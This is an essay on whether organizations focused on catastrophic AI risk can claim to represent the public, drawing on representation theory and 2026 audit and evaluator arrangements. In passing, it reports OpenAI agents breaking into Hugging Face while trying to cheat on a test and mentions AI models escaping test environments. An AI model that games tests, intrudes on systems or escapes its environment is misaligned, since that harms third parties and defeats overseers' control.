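# Can organizations focused on catastrophic AI risk claim to represent the public?

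## The organizations and why their standing is in question

AI safety organizations are nonprofits that work mainly to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from artificial intelligence. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or societal collapse. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Some of these organizations test commercial AI models, some lobby for legislation, and some hold street protests. Many say their work protects humanity, often including people not yet born.

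Critics reply that humanity never asked the safety organizations to represent it. They describe these organizations as a small, socially narrow group funded by a few very rich donors. The dispute is about legitimacy, which an actor has when others have good reason to accept its exercise of a public role. Legitimacy is separate from being right or popular. A seismologist can be right about a coming earthquake and still have no authority to close a city's bridges.

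### What the organizations do

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI models can do without human help and how dangerous that might be. It began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with limited access before the model's release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a later post on an online forum for safety researchers, repeats a caveat from that time that ARC would still have to test the final version, and train the model further itself, before it could reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities. The post describes METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, for which the companies provided some non-public access and computing credits, and argues for formal arrangements. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for work that includes risk assessments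 and incident investigations.

Redwood Research, in Berkeley, works mainly on what it calls AI control, safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on computers with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that METR and Redwood investigated together. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that three researchers spent a total of six days on site. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below a human researcher's.

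Other groups try to influence policy. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, also does research but is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Encode AI began in 2020 as a student organization and became one of the official sponsors of SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The Future of Life Institute wrote the March 2023 open letter that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

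PauseAI and ControlAI appeal directly to the public. PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, relies heavily on volunteers who protest outside company offices and demand an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI, based in London, briefs legislators individually and gives citizens tools to write to their representatives.

Several organizations do more than one of these kinds of work, but the difference still matters when deciding how much to defer to them. METR's readers have to trust its method, though another laboratory could in principle repeat the test. A legislator who accepts PauseAI's demand is accepting a judgment that no test can settle about how much society should give up for safety.

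### Where the people and the money came from

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to find where money and time do the most good. In an explainer carried by The Standard of Hong Kong in October 2026, the news agency AFP traces the movement to a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to start GiveWell, which analyzes how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away at least a tenth of their income.

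If distance in space makes no moral difference, perhaps distance in time makes none either. This idea leads to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, or, in a strong version, the overriding one. Part of the argument is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so an event that ended humanity would kill the eight billion people alive today and prevent every life that would have followed. Even a very small cut in the probability of such an event can outweigh, in expectation, a large benefit to people now living. Someone who accepts this and thinks AI could cause extinction has a reason to put AI ahead of malaria. People can also worry about AI without this philosophy, since extinction within a few decades would kill people who are alive today.

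The worry about AI is older than EA. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and an online community, the rationalists, grew up around his writing. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005, brought the subject into academia, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide readership. The rationalist and effective altruist communities shared many members, and effective altruist donors took up the concern. Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, which distributes much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Together with a few smaller grantmakers, it funded much of the early field.

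People from the same circles also built and financed the companies. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur now serving 25 years for fraud, championed EA and was an early investor in Anthropic. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement. Many in the Trump administration nonetheless treat EA as the source of exaggerated fears about AI, and a safety organization that seeks a public role in Washington now has to answer questions about ties to EA even if it has none.

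### Why a regulator might want a third party in the room

The best-known case for giving such groups a formal role predates the debate over AI. Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, made it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book about how governments get firms to obey. They held that regulation works well when inspectors can be lenient with firms that cooperate and tough on firms that cheat. This requires officials to have discretion and to deal with the same managers year after year. Under those same conditions, a firm can also capture its regulator. An official may come to see the firm's problems as his own, or hope for a job there, and let a violation pass.

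Their remedy was tripartism, in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a third player. The group sees all the information that the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. These rights depend on each other, because the group needs the information to recognize a bad deal and the power to act to do more than complain about it. With all three, the group can bring a case that a captured official has dropped, so the firm would have to win over both the regulator and the group.

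One objection is that the firm may capture the group. The group can also punish firms that cooperate, which would destroy the give-and-take that made the system work. Ayres and Braithwaite answered the worry about capture with contestability. Every member of the group receives the information, so a rival can expose leaders who have become too lenient, and other groups can compete for the seat.

In a factory, the workers who bear the danger can belong to a union and vote out a safety representative who neglects inspections. Catastrophic risk from AI falls on everyone, including people who have never heard of METR and people who are not yet born. They have no membership list and no vote. An organization that took the third seat on their behalf would have real power over the other two parties, but the people it claimed to represent would have no obvious way to take the seat back.

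### The openings of 2026

None of this would trouble a legislator much if nobody were offering seats. In the United States, companies and governments now are.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts described the accord's four layers of checks: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that verifies those controls, third-party auditors who assess them, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits and enforces remedies. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. On December 3, the signatories agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to aim for the board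 committees to first meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is to work with consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and others, and to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials want to hear the public's views rather than an auditor's, so any organization that takes part as a public interest group is making a claim about whom it represents.

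In September, Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access." On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work, and named expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with a lower tier of access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

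OpenAI followed on November 16 with more restrictive terms for four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, as Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week engagement. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems right based on the published terms.

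Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, and the public will receive a redacted summary. The requirement does not take effect until January 1, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. New York's law requires only a single audit, when a developer grows large enough to fall under it. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that Illinois would have private actors make "highly subjective determinations," according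 to WTOP News's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

That objection applies more strongly to the federal proposal. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, would create "independent verification organizations" licensed by the Commerce Department. Under the June draft, verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate as well as check the company against its own framework, according to *The best AI bill yet may not get far* in the AI newsletter Transformer. A Trahan aide told the newsletter that the bill itself would require companies to do what the verifiers thought necessary. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to retain a verifier, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege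 for Incumbents* in Amuse on X, a newsletter critical of the bill. The nonprofit Fathom says it developed the verification model. It is funded by philanthropists and refuses corporate donations, so private donors also paid for the design of the public role.

The bill is not law and may never become law in this form. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote. By December 1 Trahan was rewriting the text and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. A rival bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, dated November 10, would have the National Security Agency review new models. MeriTalk reported in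 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that Gottheimer argues outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government.

These arrangements only partly fit Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme. METR's staff at Anthropic see a great deal, but they cannot prosecute anyone, and their main means of pressure is publication. The developers also choose their own evaluators, which no theorist of tripartism would recommend. Much of the work is auditing, though, and an auditor who checks a company against its own written promises needs skill and independence from the company, but not a public mandate. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to decide whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and expertise alone cannot determine whom it should be acceptable to.

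### The decision in front of the reader

When a safety organization asks a legislator or regulator for a role of this kind in the name of the public, the official should first establish what it is claiming, because most of the questions that follow don't apply to an organization that offers only sound measurements. If it does claim to speak for people, the official should next examine its staff and donors, which are matters of record and show whose outlook and money are behind the request. The official should then find out whether the organization's apparent popular support is genuine, and whether the public agrees with it on the specific measure at hand. The claim to speak for future generations needs separate treatment, since they can't be polled. The next question is what anyone could do to the organization if it got the public's interests wrong. The official should decide on the role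 last, and may well offer a different one from the one requested.

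## Sorting out what is being claimed

An organization that asks for a public role "on behalf of humanity" might mean that it knows about a danger to everyone, that it cares about everyone, or that everyone has somehow backed it. Political theorists have long distinguished such claims. Most begin with Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which examines what people mean when they say one person represents another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* groups her answers into four views. It divides the view about formal arrangements into authorization and accountability, making five senses in all.

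Authorization means that a constituency (the people someone speaks for) gives a representative the right to speak for them, as in an election. Accountability means that the representative must later explain her conduct to people who can judge it and penalize her for it. A representative may also resemble her constituents in background or experience, which theorists call descriptive representation. She may stand for them as a symbol, as a monarch stands for a country, but only as long as people respond to her that way. Or she may act for them, which means pursuing their interests and answering them when they object.

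Someone can often represent people in one of these senses but not in another. A lawyer acts for a client she doesn't resemble. A jury roughly resembles the public, although no juror ran for office, and a senator with a valid mandate can neglect everyone who voted for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the ordinary idea of representation holds representatives to incompatible standards. *Political representation in modern liberal and democratic regimes*, an encyclopedia introduction, describes one such conflict, an old one between the delegate, who does what constituents want, and the trustee, who does what he thinks is good for them. A safety organization that demands a halt to AI training against the wishes of most people can only defend itself as a trustee. An organization that cites a favorable poll presents itself more as a delegate.

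No safety organization has authorization from humanity, and none could get it. On most standard accounts, this means none can claim to represent the public. Montanaro's *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* describes those accounts as holding that an actor without formal authorization and accountability acts undemocratically, whatever good it does. She and several other theorists think this conclusion is too hasty, though for different reasons.

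### Speaking for people who never asked

Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) treats representation as something that people assert and others accept or reject. The singer Bono, for example, once said that he represented Africans who had no voice. He admitted that they hadn't asked him to and called this cheeky, but hoped they were glad. In Saward's scheme, such a claim has five parts. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is an idea of some group. The fifth part, the referent, is the actual people in that group.

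In a PauseAI protest outside a company's office, the organizers are the maker and the protesters are the subject. The object is a picture of the public as people whose lives the company is risking. The referent is the eight billion people alive, most of whom have never heard of PauseAI. The audience is the company's staff and any reporters who turn up. The object can differ greatly from the referent even if everyone at the protest is honest.

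Some of Saward's readers would drop the referent. *Making representations* criticizes it as an "unnecessary metaphysical flourish" that rarely figures even in Saward's own examples. In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Thomas Fossen keeps it but explains it in practical terms. He also distinguishes two meanings of "represent," which are acting for someone and portraying someone as something, the way a cartoonist portrays a minister as a fox. An organization that describes the public as frightened of AI is portraying the public, accurately or not, but doesn't thereby gain any right to act for it. For an official, the referent is worth keeping because a pollster can question it.

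Saward also argued that a claim can create the constituency it names. Workers in separate factories became "the working class" partly because organizers addressed them as a class. Similarly, "everyone whom advanced AI endangers" hardly saw itself as a group until people began to speak in its name. Montanaro, in *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination*, sees a democratic opportunity in this, because once someone has claimed to speak for a people, its members have something definite to accept or reject.

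In Saward's approach, those who claim to represent people can also shape the people who are supposed to judge the claim. *Systemic Representation* identifies this as a central worry, since representatives may mobilize constituencies by framing and manipulation. If a campaign persuades people that they are in mortal danger and then reports that they support it, their support is real but is weak evidence that the campaign was following their views. A claim can also be accepted by the wrong judges. Ten senators who accept that an organization speaks for the public are an audience for the claim, and their acceptance can't stand in for the public's. *Systemic Representation* proposes standards that vary with an actor's place in a democratic system. On that view, a group with a seat in a negotiation should probably have to meet a higher standard than a group that only campaigns in public.

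Laura Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* gives more exact conditions. It discusses the "self-appointed representative," an actor that gives a constituency a political presence before some audience without having won an election. The aid charity Oxfam is her standard example. She starts from the idea that people should have influence over decisions that affect them. Elections give votes by territory, so they leave out many affected people, such as foreign farmers under another country's trade rules. A self-appointed representative can give those people a political presence. In her view, this counts as democratic when they can authorize the representative and hold it to account by other means, for instance by joining and leaving it, or by endorsing and repudiating it in public. She concludes that self-appointed representatives can meet these conditions but don't always do so.

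Montanaro's most useful distinction for safety organizations is between the affected constituency, who bear the consequences of a group's advocacy, and the authorizing constituency, whose support keeps the group going. These may be different people. She calls the representation skewed if donors and members can reward or punish the group and the affected people can't. For example, PauseAI's volunteers can quit, but a nurse in Manila who would live under the global halt PauseAI wants has no similar way to put pressure on it. The nurse probably has no idea that anyone is speaking for her, and an organization can't treat her silence as consent. Montanaro's conditions are hard to apply here because they work best for a constituency with some organization of its own, and a constituency that includes everyone has none.

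Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, would get around this by representing discourses as well as people. A discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue, with its own assumptions and vocabulary. In one discourse about AI, systems smarter than people could escape human control. In another, companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from the harm they do now, and in a third, every year of delay costs lives that better medicine would have saved. One person may find two of these persuasive, so no single spokesperson could represent all her views. Good deliberation also needs to include every serious viewpoint, however few people hold it. Dryzek and Niemeyer therefore suggest choosing people who can speak well for each discourse, either in a formal "Chamber of Discourses" or through less formal processes in public debate. They think the idea suits settings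 such as the international system, which has no well-defined demos (a body of people entitled to decide together).

This gives a safety organization a respectable reason to be at a hearing even if it has no members. But a discourse is included because it is a distinct and serious view, regardless of how many people share it, so the organization can ask to be heard but has a poor basis for claiming a veto. Someone also has to draw up the list of discourses and might leave one out.

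### Why "who elected you?" may be the wrong question

Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, thinks all these accounts focus on the wrong problem. Her main example is Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, which required companies to show that their minerals either did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or had not contributed to the conflict there. Two campaign groups, ENOUGH and Global Witness, helped write the section. Rubenstein says they also influenced who spoke at a later official roundtable on the rules, though ENOUGH denied any involvement in it. Academics and activists, some of them Congolese, had warned that mining companies would leave and put tens of thousands of miners out of work. Rubenstein judges that this largely happened, but ENOUGH disputes it.

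If a critic objects that the two groups represented the miners badly, the groups can easily reply that they never claimed to represent the miners and only gave an expert opinion on American legislation. Rubenstein noticed that aid organizations nearly always talk this way. In 2012 she searched the websites of 15 of the largest and found none that claimed to represent the poor.

She gives three reasons to stop arguing about representation. First, nobody can agree on when it is happening. If it depends on how an organization describes itself, any group can escape the standard by denying that it represents anyone. If it depends on the audience's impression, the organization has no say in which standard applies to it. If it depends on the organization's activities, most of them also fit some other description, such as reporting facts. Second, much advocacy isn't representation, because groups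 also brief officials, support other organizations and press governments to keep promises. Third, when aid groups do represent people, they are often second best at it. It may be right for them to make way for a local organization, but if they aimed to be good representatives, they would try harder to speak for others.

Rubenstein would instead judge such groups by how they use "quasi-governmental" power, the power to shape what coercive institutions do. A group misuses this power when it seriously damages the basic interests of vulnerable people or displaces others who have a better claim to speak for them. It also misuses it by becoming more able to affect people's lives without any pressure to consider their wishes, or by exploiting a partner's weak bargaining position. In her view, ENOUGH and Global Witness displaced people with a better claim to speak, even if the law turns out to have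 helped.

Oxfam did better in Ghana. In 2011, it and three Ghanaian organizations published a report attacking the national health insurance scheme. The report put coverage as low as 18 percent, while official figures implied 62 percent. Ghanaian officials denounced the report and later changed how they counted. Nobody had elected Oxfam, but it was working in a democracy where many people could publicly dispute its claims.

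Rubenstein's argument applies well to organizations that help write AI laws, such as Encode AI with California's SB 53 or Fathom with the verification model behind the FRONTIER Act. An official can ask whom they crowded out, perhaps unions or consumer groups, without first deciding whether they "represent" anybody. But the argument still relies on the idea of representation more than she suggests. She tells groups to make way for "more legitimate" representatives, and someone then has to explain what makes one representative more legitimate than another. She also admits that her principles come from two cases and don't settle what to do when they conflict. A safety organization could accept every one of them and reply that a little displacement is justified to prevent extinction. Rubenstein anticipated that kind of reply, and answered that the campaigners on Congolese minerals could have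 defended themselves the same way while helping to silence people who warned that the law would fail.

### Holding developers to account without representing anyone

Rubenstein also described what may be safety organizations' best defence. Her 2007 article discusses surrogate accountability, in which a third party holds a powerful actor to account on behalf of people who cannot do it themselves. Ordinarily, the people an actor affects would set a standard, find out how the actor behaved, and punish the actor if it fell short. A surrogate does some or all of this in their place.

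The defence is that AI developers expose everyone to some risk, but most people can't see inside a laboratory or penalize one. On this view, a safety organization may be able to do both, even if the only penalty it can impose is to publish what it finds. It can therefore hold developers to account on the public's behalf without a mandate, just as a passer-by can report a fire without one.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used similar reasoning in a 2024 letter that asked for protection for people who criticize their employers. The Hill reported that they described themselves as "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public." They said this was true as long as government oversight was not effective, and a surrogate's case does weaken as the public gains ways to act for itself. They didn't claim public backing, and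 didn't need it, because they were asking for the freedom to tell the public what they knew.

The surrogate accountability defence works only when someone other than the surrogate sets the standard, as when METR checks Anthropic against the company's own published safety rules. Suppose an organization decides that a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe is too high and demands that a laboratory close. Someone with an incurable disease might accept that chance for the sake of faster medical progress. The organization is enforcing its own view of how much risk other people should bear. It can defend that view only by arguing that it serves the public's interests or that the public shares it, and surrogate accountability was supposed to make such claims unnecessary. Most campaigning on AI is about what the standard should be, so the defence works much better for evaluators than for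 campaigners.

Even evaluators can be captured. A surrogate that depends on a company for access may go easy on it, and the people it acts for usually can't correct that.

### The wording of four public statements

These distinctions help clarify what the signatories of the best-known public statements claimed, which is often less than admirers and critics suppose.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence urging the world to make preventing extinction by AI "a global priority," on a level with preventing pandemics. Its signatories speak for themselves, and according to the preamble, the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously. The list labels signatories "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures." Dario Amodei is in the first category, and Sam Altman is in the second with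 the musician Grimes and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, also signed, but his election to represent a California district gave him no mandate to rank the world's dangers.

This is a claim to have expertise, not to represent anyone, but expertise can support only part of it. A computer scientist may know better than most people whether an AI system could escape control. Whether that danger belongs beside pandemics on the world's agenda also depends on what else the world could do with its money and attention, and a computer scientist has no special knowledge of that.

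The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) is more complicated, because its "we" changes meaning. The "we" who call on laboratories to pause are the signatories. But when the letter says "we must ask ourselves" questions such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", "we" can only be humanity. The signatories then declare that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

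In that sentence, the signatories challenge other people's authority without saying who has any. People can point out that Sam Altman lacks a mandate without having one themselves, but doing so doesn't give them one. The signatories wanted AI laboratories and independent experts to write the safety rules during the pause, and other outside experts to oversee them, though none of these people are elected. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and they called for new regulators, so elected officials have a real place in the plan. Several signatories were themselves unelected technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI company Stability AI.

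The letter is best read as a claim of concern for everyone's interests, based on cited research and the standing of its signatories. A copy dated May 2023 lists 27,565 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 31,810. Numbers that large could tempt an organization to claim more. A year later, the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre 2024) that the letter "represented the widespread and rapidly growing concern" about AI. He wrote that it represented a concern, which is close to what Dryzek and Niemeyer have in mind, and not that it represented the people who feel it.

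The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in." According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. Hinton's signature adds expertise. The signatures of a British prince and an American populist are closer to representation in Pitkin's symbolic sense, because they suggest that the worry crosses political lines. By July 2026 the institute's page showed 71,390 signatures, all from people who had chosen to sign.

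The signatories claim no mandate for themselves here either. But the Future of Life Institute's announcement accuses companies of pursuing the technology without "broad public consent," which makes the public's agreement the test of who may act. Under the statement, developers would need strong public support before the prohibition could end, but the text names no level of support that a government would need before imposing it.

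One argument for the asymmetry is that people usually need others' consent to expose them to a danger, but not to leave things as they are. But if superintelligence would have cured diseases, a prohibition would also harm people, and they would not have consented to wait. The institute evidently doesn't rely on the asymmetry alone, since it also published polling in its favor, which Mowshowitz cited in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. By publishing the polling, it added a claim that the public already agrees.

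In "Pacing the Frontier," published on July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). They want the means to slow down if it becomes necessary, but are not asking for a slowdown now.

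*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved by a GitHub user on launch day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Many people with inside knowledge signed, but they are a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) reproduces a count by Andrew Trask that put signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Senior researchers seem to have signed at much higher rates. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the effort as companies.

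The signatories write that "society at large may need the option to buy time," which is a statement about everyone's interests, but they don't claim that society has asked for it. The letter carries weight because of where its signatories work. Representative Josh Gottheimer relied on this when he endorsed the letter a week later, citing warnings "from the people building them" (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, explicitly disclaimed any right to decide, writing that democratic processes should set the pace of AI and that the public first needs better information.

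Even as evidence of what insiders believe, the letter needs careful reading. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organization that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, complained about the phrase "address emerging risks." He suspected that readers would take it to mean the recent escapes of AI models from their test environments, while signatories meant AI systems that might replace humanity. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, agreed that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defended it as the way to get so many people to sign. He may well be right about the tactics, but the more meanings a sentence allows, the less readers can infer from a long list of names about what the signatories believe. This applies to all four statements.

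### Four claims to test separately

When an organization invokes the public, an official can sort its assertions into four kinds of claim. The organization may make several at once, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

"We know something" is a claim to expertise. Its credibility depends on methods, access and past accuracy, and the people making it don't need to represent anyone. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement and of "Pacing the Frontier" mostly make this claim.

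An organization that says "We serve the public's interests" is claiming to act as a trustee. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on how well known or popular the organization is. People disagree about what the public's interests are, so the official has to know whose idea of them the organization is using, and who would be harmed if that idea turned out to be wrong.

An organization that says "the public agrees with us" is making a factual claim as the public's delegate. Polls and genuine membership help show whether it is true, but expertise does not. The claim also has to specify what the public agrees with, because someone who worries about AI doesn't necessarily support a prohibition on superintelligence, let alone the organization proposing it.

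"We speak for future people" needs its own test, even though it sounds like an extension of serving the public's interests. Saward's and Montanaro's tests both depend on someone who can eventually accept or reject the claim, and people who don't exist yet can do neither. None of the four statements names future people as a constituency, although they are often part of the wider case for the organizations' work. The claim matters most when it conflicts with what living people want. If most voters would accept a certain risk from AI and an organization still demands a prohibition for the sake of later generations, an official has to decide how much that claim can justify on its own, without the other three.

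## Checking who staffs the organizations and whose values they carry

The staff of safety organizations can differ from the public in background and in values. Critics usually allege both, and often treat the difference in background as proof of the difference in values. Data on the organizations' employees is scarce, so most claims about them rest on surveys of related groups.

### Who the people are

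The largest of these surveys covers the effective altruism movement, and 2,078 people answered it in 2024. About 69 percent were men and 26 percent women, 75 percent were white, and the median age was 31. Almost 30 percent of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25. Politically, 70 percent leaned left and 4.5 percent right. In the 2022 round, which asked about religion, about 80 percent were atheist, agnostic or not religious.

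Nobody knows how closely the survey's respondents match the whole movement. Their number fell by about 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, and the researchers who run the survey suspect that less committed members often skip it.

The survey is also a poor proxy for AI safety, which is probably more male and less left-wing than effective altruism. A separate survey in 2024 reached about 250 effective altruists and about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend. Men outnumbered women by roughly two to one among the effective altruists and by almost nine to one among the researchers. About 80 percent of the effective altruists called themselves progressive, compared with about 55 percent of the researchers, and only four of the researchers were conservatives.

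This second survey has its own problems. The organizers found nearly all the respondents by posting on two online forums. The researchers among them included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as METR and Redwood. One reader suspected that the respondents were mostly junior. The organizers replied that about 80 percent of the researchers had funding for their work and about 75 percent had been doing it for more than a year.

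The best evidence on who is entering the field comes from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with experienced AI safety researchers. According to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, women were 31 percent of the applicants who gave their gender in the summer 2026 round, up from 24 percent three rounds earlier. About 7 percent of the women and 8 percent of the men met the mentors' standard, a gap small enough to be chance. Most of the imbalance comes from who applies, so changing how MATS picks its fellows would do little to reduce it.

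*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. About 68 percent had a doctorate or were finishing one, and the sample leaned toward rich Western countries. These figures are weak evidence about the staff of a campaign group, because 71 percent of the respondents worked in universities and many AI ethicists do not want to be associated with the safety organizations.

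AI researchers in general are hardly more representative of the public, at least by sex. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed about 500 of them, and 85 percent were men. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) cites an estimate that women make up about 22 percent of the AI field. An official who turns away safety organizations as unrepresentative but keeps meeting AI developers isn't hearing from a wider range of people.

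All this supports a rough picture of a field that is young, mostly male, highly educated and rarely conservative. It doesn't show who works at a particular organization, so an official who wants to know should ask the organization.

Even good data on staff members' backgrounds wouldn't show what they value. Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the effective altruism survey, found in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that demographics played only a limited part in which causes people favored, and that involvement in the movement mattered far more. Highly engaged people rated AI risk higher, while less engaged people put more weight on climate change and poverty. Women and non-binary respondents also tended to rate climate change and global poverty higher, but these differences were modest compared with those between more and less engaged people.

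Everyone in that survey had already joined the movement, so the result can't show what women outside it would want from AI policy. It does suggest that if an organization kept recruiting from the same circles, its staff could match the country's demographics and still think alike.

### The charge that the values are unusual

The fullest case against those values came from inside the field, in *Democratising Risk* (2021) by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at a similar center in Cambridge. Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which they trace to Nick Bostrom's early papers and find in most of the field's popular books. They published a revised version as a book chapter in 2024.

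The approach combines strong longtermism with transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanists think it would be good for people to use technology to become more than human, with far longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, including by creating additional happy people. A person who holds all three views will see an immense, technologically advanced future as the main thing at stake.

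These beliefs also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes both extinction and a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity," which is roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature achievable. Cremer and Kemp point out that, on this definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would one that died in a nuclear war.

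The philosopher Toby Ord later offered a more neutral definition: the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He suggested that people should first make themselves safe and then reflect at length on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They also note that Ord's own account of a good future gives a lot of space to settling other planets.

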